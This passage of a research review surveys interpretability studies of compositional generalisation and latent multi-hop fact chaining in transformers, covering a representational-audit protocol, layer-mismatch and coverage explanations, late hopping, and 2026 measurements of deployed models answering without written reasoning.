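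The network also learned the non-compositional part of its solution first. In translation, the accuracy that remained after erasure stopped changing after about 200 of the 500 passes through the training data, while the subnetwork's full accuracy kept rising. When the researchers added sentences with relative clauses on direct and indirect objects, the whole network improved by about 40% on indirect objects, and most of that gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammatical information. More varied training data therefore seems to have changed both how the network solved the task and how often it succeeded.

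### Auditing a claim about representations

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) introduced BOUNDED-RS, a procedure for deciding whether a representation explains a model's systematic behaviour. The procedure combines several kinds of evidence and specifies in advance what researchers can claim from each pattern of results.

The data consist of 96 matched sets of seven sentences. In one set, two sentences might say that a brisk Freya helps a careful Kira, one in a simple active form and the other often in a harder form, such as the passive. The other five replace the agent, replace the theme, replace both, swap the two people's roles, or swap "brisk" and "careful". Cao and Wang fine-tuned T5-small on 64 sets and held out 32. The training sets included passives and relative clauses, but never both in the same sentence. The model parsed every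 held-out sentence correctly, including those that combined the two.

The researchers then tested whether they could read the roles of agent and theme from the model's hidden states, and made three kinds of change while the model was producing its answer:

- **Interchange** moves the role information from one sentence of a set to another, to see whether the answer changes accordingly.
- **Necessity** removes or weakens the information, to see whether the answer gets worse in the expected way.
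- **Repair** copies the information from the simple sentence into the harder one with the same meaning.

Each effect has to be larger than that of the strongest control, such as moving the information for the wrong role. One further check rejects changes that produce unnatural hidden states, and another rejects effects that don't appear on the expected sentences.

A formula converts each measurement x into a score between 0 and 1,

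score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − τ)/s)),

where τ is the threshold and s sets how quickly the score rises around it. In one matched set, interchange had an effect of 0.512 and the strongest control 0.181, a difference of 0.331. With τ = 0.245 and s = 0.05, the score is 0.85, which counts in favour of causal use. Cao and Wang set the thresholds using models built to have a known status, before they interpreted the results for the model under study. The scores and checks lead to one of four verdicts:

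| Verdict | Pattern of evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The information is not reliably readable, or not tied to the behaviour |
| Present-only | It is readable, but there is too little evidence that the model uses it |
| Causal-use | It is readable, changing it has a specific effect, and the checks pass |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, conflicting or too close to call |

One threshold is surprisingly lenient. The procedure compares how well a probe can decode a word's role with how well it can decode the word's position, and the threshold for the difference (role minus position) is −0.086. The test can therefore support the presence of role information even when position is slightly easier to decode, so the evidence for it must come mainly from the interventions.

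### The verdicts on binding and geometry

Cao and Wang first tested role–filler binding, which received the verdict Causal-use in all five training runs of T5-small and all three of the larger T5-base. On 96 pairs of SLOG sentences, the verdict was Causal-use in two runs out of three and Undetermined in the third. Cao and Wang also created what was in effect a routing failure by reducing the decoder's attention to the encoder to a quarter of its normal strength. The procedure detected the failure, as the verdict changed to Present-only although the role information remained readable.

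The geometry explanation attributes systematic behaviour to patterns spread across the hidden states, such as relations between successive steps of the output. The explanation received a verdict of Unsupported. Cao and Wang examined 36 candidate patterns of three kinds, and none passed. For two of the kinds, too few candidates survived an initial screening, so only the 12 patterns linking output steps reached the decisive causal test. The procedure found such a pattern when the researchers had deliberately built one into a model. But none of the three detectors passed validation in ordinarily trained models, and the search didn't cover non-linear patterns or the features that sparse autoencoders extract. The result therefore rules out little beyond the candidates tested and doesn't show that geometry is irrelevant.

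Cao and Wang also compared decision rules on 41 cases constructed so that they knew which were causal; 34 of them were not. Treating any readable information as causal misclassified 13 of those 34, and relying on interventions without the extra checks misclassified 7. The full procedure misclassified one, and it correctly identified all seven causal cases.

The comparison is good evidence against inferring from a probe alone that a model uses the information. The advantage over unchecked interventions is less clear, because the full procedure returned Undetermined in six cases. All six must have been non-causal, so abstaining could account for the entire drop from seven errors to one. Abstaining may still be the right response to weak evidence.

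A larger difficulty for explaining failures is that the main model already succeeds. The audit supports the claim that role information contributes to its correct answers, but not that missing or unused role information causes the errors on COGS and SLOG. The models are also small, and nearly all the sentences come from templates. A routing failure should produce the verdict Present-only, which is the procedure's least reliable verdict. On models built so that Present-only was the correct verdict, the procedure was right for one of two in the binding tests and one of three in the geometry tests.

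## Chaining two facts in small transformers

When a deployed language model answers a two-hop question correctly, researchers usually cannot tell whether it chained two facts or memorised the answer from its training text. They therefore train small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which rules out outside knowledge and lets them control which facts appear only alone in training and which also appear in chains. The prompt contains only the question, so the model has to recall the facts from its weights.

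Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed an experiment that many later studies have adapted. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. For example, two facts might be that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's rival is Cleo. The two-hop question is then the sequence "Ada, teacher, rival", the answer is Cleo, and Ben is the bridge entity. The training data contained every fact on its own, along with many two-hop questions and their answers, built from only 95% of the facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

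An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new in-distribution questions, which chain two facts from the 95%, was at most 9.2%. With roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement *grokking*. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions, which chain two isolated facts, was still zero after 2 million steps.

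Using the logit lens and patching, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model works in two stages. The lower layers look up Ada's teacher and hold "Ben" at the position of the word "teacher" by layer 5. The upper layers then combine "Ben" with "rival" to find Cleo. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact about Ben's rival. Training does not encourage the model to store that copy if the fact never comes second in a chain.

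The same account explains why grokking happens. With nine training chains per fact, a model that memorises everything must store ten items for each fact, whereas a model that chains needs at most two copies of it. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, slowly pushes the model towards chaining because it requires less storage. As this explanation predicts, models grokked sooner when there were more chains per fact, while adding entities with that ratio held fixed made little difference.

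The ordinary transformer did generalise out-of-distribution when it had to compare two entities' attributes, such as their ages. Comparison also takes two facts, but the model looks them up in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs to store each fact only once. The model therefore has difficulty using one fact to find the next.

### Which of the two facts matters

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test combined two isolated facts, so it could not show which of them caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested all four combinations of isolated facts and facts seen in training chains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same four tests to find out what goes wrong inside an eight-layer model. In the table, I stands for a fact that the model saw in training chains and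 O for an isolated fact.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | In training chains | In training chains | About 100% |
| OI | Isolated | In training chains | Over 80% |
| IO | In training chains | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model could use an isolated fact as the first in a chain but not as the second. Ye and colleagues showed that a fact's position in the training chains also matters. They used certain facts first in training chains but never second. The model then failed whenever one of these facts came second in a test chain, while its other answers were unaffected.

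### What the hidden states contain

Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens. At the position of "teacher", the probability of "Ben" was high by layer 5. At the position of "rival", the probability of "rival" began to fall after layer 5 and that of "Cleo" began to rise. This pattern agrees with the two stages Wang and colleagues had described, and it suggested where to look for the bridge entity.

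However, a model can still fail to answer correctly when the bridge entity can be decoded from its internal states. Ye and colleagues decoded it from 92.1% of the relevant layer-5 states while their model was still memorising and could not answer new questions. Later, when the model could handle the II test but not the OI test, they decoded it from 81.3% of the states that came from isolated facts.

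Zhang and colleagues used patching to test whether the upper layers could use the bridge. Suppose another fact is that Dan's neighbour is Ben. They took the layer-5 state for "Ben" from "Dan, neighbour" and put it into the question "Ada, teacher, rival". If the model still answers "Cleo", the two states for Ben are interchangeable. Early in training, these swaps usually failed. The success rate for states from chained facts then rose with accuracy on the II test, and the rate for states from isolated facts rose later, with accuracy on the OI test. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that position.

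These results explain the successes by showing that the model comes to encode Ben the same way however it reaches him, so an isolated first fact eventually produces a representation the upper layers can use. The results also rule out a missing bridge entity as the main cause of the IO failures, because the model was trained on chains that use the first fact in that test.

Zhang and colleagues next asked what the upper layers do when the model recalls a single fact. For inputs such as "Ben, rival", they looked for a matrix W that would turn the layer-5 state at "rival" into the final state at the same position:

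h_final ≈ W h₅.

The match was nearly perfect on facts held out from the fitting. For two-hop questions, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually over the later layers. This suggests that when the question is about a single fact, the lower layers have already found Cleo and the upper layers only convert that answer into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers still have to do a lookup.

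A good linear fit shows only a correlation, but a second experiment supports this reading. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from "rival" to "Ben" in layers 6 to 8, the model still recalled most single facts. On two-hop questions, blocking attention from "rival" to "teacher" in the same layers reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### The diagnosis and two repairs

Zhang and colleagues conclude that practice on single facts teaches the upper layers to output items rather than reason from them. This goes slightly too far, because the same layers do look up facts that came second in training chains. They lack the facts that appeared only on their own in training, as Wang and colleagues had proposed. On either account, the model fails because it stores the second fact only in layers that have already run by the time it could use that fact.

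If this diagnosis is right, teaching the isolated facts to the upper layers should repair the model. Zhang and colleagues collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from the training chains. They fed pairs of states that corresponded to isolated facts, such as those for "Ben" and "rival", directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answer. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its existing abilities. The extra training contained no new chains and took under an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training, yet accuracy on the IO and OO tests rose substantially. This is unusually direct evidence for the diagnosis, because the repair targets little besides the suspected fault.

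The other repair changes the architecture so that the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. Facts the model learns in the lower half are then also available in the upper half. Wang and colleagues had already found that similar weight sharing allows out-of-distribution chaining, though the model learns it slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, a model with shared weights scored 97% on the IO test and 84% on the OO test, although they report about 60% for OO elsewhere in the paper. Sharing also made the model's encodings more uniform. The state for Ben in the middle of a chain had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with his state when the prompt named him, compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

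Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the effect of extra practice from that of shared weights. They left the weights unshared and trained the upper four layers on every fact in the form the bottom layer normally receives. Accuracy on the IO test rose to nearly 100%, which supports the diagnosis. But accuracy on the OI test fell to about 6%, apparently because the extra training repaired the second step but damaged the first by disturbing the common encoding of the bridge entity.

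Sharing weights also helped with facts about real people. On questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database, a model with shared weights scored 79% on the IO test and 66% on OO. However, Zhang and colleagues had to select a densely connected part of the database. They cite work suggesting that grokking needs about 5.4 training chains per fact, whereas one standard collection of multi-hop questions provides about 0.5. Ordinary text may rarely provide the conditions these circuits need to form.

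### The coverage principle

The layer-mismatch account is about where a transformer stores its facts. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) instead look only at the data. They ask which new questions a learner could answer by replacing one fragment of a familiar question with an equivalent one. They call two fragments functionally equivalent if they lead to the same answer whenever the rest of the input is the same.

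Suppose that Ada's teacher and Dan's neighbour are both Ben. The table shows six possible questions about him, three of which appear in training.

| Fragment | …'s rival | …'s doctor | …'s landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's teacher | Cleo (in training) | Eli (in training) | Not in training |
| Dan's neighbour | Cleo (in training) | Not in training | Not in training |

The two "rival" questions have the same answer, which is evidence that "Ada's teacher" and "Dan's neighbour" are equivalent. One can now draw a graph with a point for each question and a line between any two that differ only by this substitution. Each column gets one line:

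- The "rival" line connects two questions from training.
- The "doctor" line connects a question from training to a new one, so the learner can infer that Dan's neighbour's doctor is Eli.
- The "landlord" line connects two new questions, so substitution gives no answer to either.

Chang and colleagues define "coverage" as the set of inputs that such lines connect to at least one training input. The coverage principle is that a learner that relies only on substitution cannot be expected to generalise beyond this set. The landlord questions resemble Zhang and colleagues' IO test. Even if the model has learned separately that Ben's landlord is Gil, that fact is not a chain and adds no line to the graph.

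A stricter learner might need more evidence before treating two fragments as equivalent. Chang and colleagues use k for the number of shared contexts required. In the table, "rival" is the only training context the two fragments share, so with k = 2 all three lines disappear and the doctor question is no longer covered.

In the later version of this work, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the number of shared contexts predicted both how soon a transformer learned to answer a question and how accurately it answered. Accuracy on questions outside coverage stayed at chance. Hidden states that shared an intermediate item were more similar than other states, by up to 0.50 in cosine similarity when the evidence was strong. Outside coverage, sharing an intermediate item made them no more similar.

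Coverage also gives an estimate of how much data a model needs. With n possible tokens there are n³ three-token inputs, so a random training set of N examples contains any one of them with probability p = N/n³. A particular third token appears in training with both of two equivalent fragments with probability p². The chance that the fragments share at least k of the n possible third tokens is roughly (np²)ᵏ. Each fragment has about n others that lead to the same intermediate item, so it can expect to match at least one of them when n(np²)ᵏ reaches 1. Solving for N gives

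N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The 2025 preprint derived this as a lower bound on the data required, and the later version proved that this much data is also enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. In experiments the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data requirement by about 4.8. Making the model roughly 20 times larger barely changed the exponent.

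Substitution works less well when one part of the input affects the answer in two ways, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In the table, this would happen if "teacher" both helped identify Ben and affected the answer directly. "Ada's teacher" and "Dan's neighbour" could then lead to different answers even though both are Ben. The only safe substitutions would be between fragments with the same relation, such as "Ada's teacher" and "Fay's teacher".

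Transformers struggled with tasks of this kind even when trained on about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible in-distribution inputs. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it encoded the intermediate item separately for each value of the ambiguous token and never formed a common encoding. Training the model to write out the intermediate item helped but did not fully solve the problem. When a model has separate encodings like these, a probe that looks for a single encoding of "Ben" could find nothing even though the model answers correctly.

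The principle is hard to refute because it applies only to learners that rely on substitution. Chang and colleagues attribute success outside coverage to other mechanisms, such as applying the same operation at several steps, and they count weight sharing among these. The principle is most useful for predicting which questions an ordinary transformer will fail, and on this it agrees with the layer-mismatch account.

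### More hops need more data and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to three and four hops. They trained a 12-layer model on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "adviser". All their tests were in-distribution. The model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, but needed 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. With 1 million four-hop examples, it scored only 6.3%.

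The growth came mainly from the number of ways to combine relations, which rises from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. It still had to chain four facts, so the length of the chain was not the main obstacle. This fits the coverage principle, since more combinations leave less evidence for each substitution.

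The order of the examples also made a large difference. When the model was trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed only 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start gave only modest gains. Coverage does not depend on the order of the examples, so it cannot explain this result by itself. Yao and colleagues found that in staged training the model first developed a mechanism for the early hops in its lower layers and then built on it.

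Probes and patching showed that the trained model found each intermediate person in a higher layer than the one before. Deeper models also did better on longer chains, as these accuracies from a smaller version of the task show.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

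Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, a model that answers k-hop questions needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on which person the question is about. The required depth grows linearly with k, but extremely slowly. For a model with 16-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem does not demand a second layer until the chain has more than 1.2 million hops. The practical case for needing more layers therefore rests on the experiments, which cover only three chain lengths.

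### Whether a fact has to appear in a chain

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the problem in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and gave each person a friend and an enemy. For one group, the pretraining data also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birth date of a person's friend. The other group appeared only in biographies. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about some members of the first group.

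The model recalled 97% of single facts about the biography-only group but correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions about them. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding to the pretraining data, and none helped this group. For people in the first group who were not in the fine-tuning data, the best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76%. Adding only statements that named the friend gave 2% accuracy, while adding sentences that left the friend unnamed raised it to 54%.

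Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in chains of facts during pretraining before it can reason about them in this way. The 76% is weaker evidence about chaining than it appears, because the pretraining data contained two-hop statements about the same people, and the model may have recalled some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations specific to each person. Their design never mixes the two groups, so it cannot show whether the first fact, the second or both must appear in chains. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that only the second fact needs to.

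Even that requirement can be avoided. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used an ordinary transformer and added no chains of isolated facts, but showed the model every fact a second time with a meaningless filler token in front. "Ben, rival, Cleo" became "filler, Ben, rival, Cleo", which puts "rival" in the position it occupies in a two-hop question. On a small set of 200 entities, accuracy on chains of two isolated facts rose from almost zero to 100%.

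The new positions alone were not enough, since accuracy on these chains did not improve when Venuto and Venuto added the filler only to isolated facts. When they added it to all the chained facts but only some of the isolated ones, accuracy improved partly. Without any training chains, the model did not learn to chain at all. On the full set of 2,000 entities, accuracy was still imperfect but rising when training ended.

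This result conflicts with Karmim and colleagues' claim that exposure to chains is necessary, at least for artificial sequences. But the two experiments are compatible, because all nine of their additions concerned the first group, and none showed the model the other group's facts in a form resembling the second half of a chain.

Sharing weights repairs the failure, but Venuto and Venuto's result shows that new training data can too. Separate weights therefore make the failure likely but not inevitable.

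The filler's success is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis. The prompt still names Ben, so the lower layers could look up his rival and leave the upper layers with nothing to learn. The filler may make a single fact resemble a chain closely enough that the model uses its existing two-hop mechanism, which would then store the isolated facts in the upper layers. That would explain why the chained facts need the filler too. Venuto and Venuto did not examine the repaired model's hidden states, but blocking attention in its upper layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

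## Chaining two facts in deployed language models

Studies of chaining in deployed models usually start from the compositionality gap. If a model has both facts needed to answer each of 100 questions but combines them correctly for only 70, the gap is 30%. Press and colleagues measured it in 2022 with questions about celebrities, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year a given person was born.

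On four tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

### Removing the shortcuts

A model can also answer a two-hop question without chaining the two facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's, or because the United States is a common answer to similar questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that for 85% of the celebrity questions from 2022, the celebrity and the answer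 appeared together in at least one document of a single public text collection. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of chaining, although the overlap doesn't prove that models used the association.

Yang and colleagues built their own test, SOCRATES, from pairs of facts in Wikidata. They removed shortcuts in three steps:

1. They dropped questions in which the starting name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States.
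2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting name and answer occurred in the same document.
3. They put each question to the model again with the starting name or the first fact missing. If the model could give the right answer both with and without that information, they excluded the question for that model.

They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge. A model's score is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly when it has both facts, so the score is roughly 100% minus the gap.

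Without chain of thought, the best of 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored only 8.4% and 7.6%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, so it could combine the same facts in writing. Scores without chain of thought depended heavily on the bridge, the item that links the two facts. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the two models scored 82.6% and 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are so low because about 96% of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country.

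Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. They also found that a smaller model, Mistral 7B, encoded the bridge more often when it was a country. But the second facts differ too. The country questions are about anthems and country codes, while the year questions are mostly about prize winners and host cities, so the type of bridge may not explain the difference.

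Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these safeguards. But some chaining was real. For OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, the researchers could confirm that the starting name and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. The model still chained the facts at some point in 13 of 110 cases, and in 12 of those it had learned the single facts first.

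### Facts that a model learns separately

Invented facts rule out shortcuts more reliably than searching the training data does. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 couples, the fine-tuning data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

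The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was at chance. In the two models whose probabilities could be measured, the correct city was then no more likely than a city that answered another question, so these models had not even partly learned to combine the facts unless they wrote out the steps.

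Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B chain facts. In the first, they trained layers 0 to 12 on the first fact of each pair and layers 12 to 24 on the second, so that the model would store the facts in the right order. They then trained the whole model on two-hop questions, but accuracy did not improve. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a layer mismatch alone should give an accuracy of about 50%, not zero.

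The second intervention rewarded the model for encoding the bridge at layer 10, at the end of the words that describe it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. This result is less informative because the model still did not encode the bridge there for the questions that the researchers wanted it to answer correctly.

The same models could combine facts under other conditions. Llama 3 8B had some success when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt listed them among facts about ten other couples. Success with shared documents is weak evidence of chaining, because the model may have linked Russ directly to Showing. Better evidence comes from an experiment that joined invented facts to real ones. For instance, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked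 who created each person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. It had only about 65% of the real facts, so even perfect chaining would have scored well below 100%.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can chain two facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining, but in their experiment that fact always came second. This fits the small transformers in the previous section, which could use an isolated fact first in a chain but not second. Real facts about programming languages may well have come second in chains during pretraining, whereas Hay's birthplace never did. One could test this explanation by teaching a model invented facts and checking whether it can use them second in a chain, after real ones.

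This explanation still has to account for the failure of the layer experiment, which put the second facts in the layers where the model should have needed them. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model encodes Hay differently as the answer to one question than as the subject of another. Their training put the fact about her birthplace into the middle layers using questions that named her. Zhang and colleagues, who successfully repaired a small transformer, trained its upper layers on hidden states taken from actual chains. That difference could explain why only the second repair worked, although the models and the training also differed in many other ways.

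### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the cause inside six open models, from Llama 3 70B down to Pythia 6.9B. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite having both facts.

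They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a variant of patching. The researcher writes a second prompt that lists several names, each followed by a short description, and ends with a dummy word. The hidden state being studied is then copied in place of the dummy word. If the model goes on to write about John Lennon, the state encoded him. This method can detect an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often fails to.

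The bridge was readable at the word "Imagine" in 46–75% of the questions the models answered correctly and in 41–78% of those they got wrong. Failure to find the bridge therefore cannot explain most of the errors. When the answer became readable, it did so later, at the last word of the question and in the middle or upper layers. Biran and colleagues propose that a model sometimes finds the bridge in layers after those that hold the second fact.

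They tested this by back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer. If the state at layer 20 encodes John Lennon, for example, inserting it at layer 5 leaves more layers in which to look up his spouse. For 32–66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the word, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

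The result shows that many of these models contained the information they needed but failed to use it, which fits a routing failure. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance. Choosing the pair also requires knowing the answer, which is why Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical repair.

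Their direct measurements of timing gave mixed results. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The differences in the other five models were smaller, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

*Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, attributes many failures to a different step, in which the model extracts the answer from a relation such as "spouse". According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they found that the upper layers often favour the bridge so strongly that it outweighs the answer. Asked about the spouse of Mozart's mother, the model would then name the mother, who is the bridge. Finding the bridge earlier might not help in such cases, because it is already available but too prominent.

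### Answers that appear before the bridge

The late-hopping diagnosis assumes that a model works through a question in order, finding the bridge in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute this for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. In Llama 3's correct answers to four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question. The first bridge became readable only at layer 5.6, at the name that starts the chain. This order would be impossible if each hop depended on the one before it.

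They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, where the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, so their results do not contradict what Biran and colleagues observed. The evidence from longer chains is mixed. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared after the first bridge on average, though the model answered only 42 of these questions correctly. A direct association between the question's wording and the answer, of the kind SOCRATES excludes, would also make the answer readable early.

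Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer. To test whether the early recall matters, they replaced hidden states with those from a run with noise added to the starting name. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the starting name. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, which suggests that the stronger model relied less on early recall.

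On this account, a model that has all the single facts can fail in two ways. The early layers may recall the later facts too weakly in a long question, or the deeper layers may not raise the answer above the bridges. Liu and colleagues saw both patterns in wrong answers, and the second resembles what Yu and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues did not try to repair either fault, so their evidence that these faults cause the errors is only correlational. Back-patching does not settle the cause either, because a second pass through the early layers could work by strengthening weak recall or by completing a hop that came too late.

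Models produce some correct answers without a readable bridge. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the logit lens showed Llama 3 3B finding a word's opposite before translating it into Spanish, but when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable. Across tasks, the presence of a bridge was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). It was more closely related to how well adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding approximated the answer's embedding (r² = 0.65). Where the approximation was close, the model tended to skip the bridge. A single mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain every two-hop answer, right or wrong.

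### Progress in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones chain facts much better. A set of questions from January 2026 includes who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. The table gives models' accuracy on these questions when they answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
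| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Many of the bridges are years or other numbers, similar to those the best models failed on in SOCRATES, although these questions were not put through the same search for shared documents. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it, but this would miss reasoning that the service did not return.

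The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions correctly and Opus 4 answered 17%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler.

In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. According to OpenAI's interface, neither model used any reasoning tokens in its 540 runs. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Four of the prompts follow the same steps, from a capital city to the airport that serves it, then to the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Each of the four identifies the city in a different way.

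| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% suggests that the length of the chain was the problem. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 runs per prompt and questions that Subramani wrote himself. A larger test suggests the same. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, also from September 2026, Astra answered all 1,000 questions in a benchmark of chained lookups, including chains of ten. GPT-5.5 answered 63%.

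### Which explanations the progress weakens

These results count most against the idea that language models cannot chain two facts in a single pass. They also weaken the explanation that some earlier failures came from having too few layers. Filler tokens go through the same layers as any other token, so they don't add layers between question and answer. If a model gets a question right only with filler, it already had enough layers to answer it. The filler may instead give it more positions at which to look up facts in parallel.

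Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 31% on two-hop questions from memory, which was worse than Opus 4. When the prompt contained tables of all the possible facts and repeated the problem, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Matching names in a table is easier than recalling facts, but the contrast suggests that the model had more trouble retrieving the second fact from its weights than handling the number of steps.

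However, putting the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. On the birth-year question in *Physics of Language Models*, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy with no other text in the prompt, somewhat better than guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The paper recommends including examples of such reasoning from early in training.

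It is unclear why Astra improved so much. Subramani estimates that the number of steps it can compute in sequence without writing them out is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone seems a poor explanation. He suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Looping would let a model return to the facts in its early layers after finding a bridge, as back-patching does by hand and shared weights do in small transformers. If Astra does loop, its success would support the layer-mismatch explanation. But Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence rather than recurrence, and Raschka, who writes about model architectures, treats the reports about Astra's design as rumours.

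The coverage explanation remains untested, because outsiders don't know what Astra's training data contained. Subramani's questions were new, which makes memorised answers unlikely, but the training data may have included many similar chains. Outsiders also can't check whether Astra's encodings overlap less than those of older models, or stay more uniform from layer to layer. Back-patching would help test whether Astra already gives its hidden states a second pass through the early layers. If it does, back-patching should correct fewer of its remaining errors than it did in Llama and Pythia. Only someone with access to Astra's hidden states could run this experiment.

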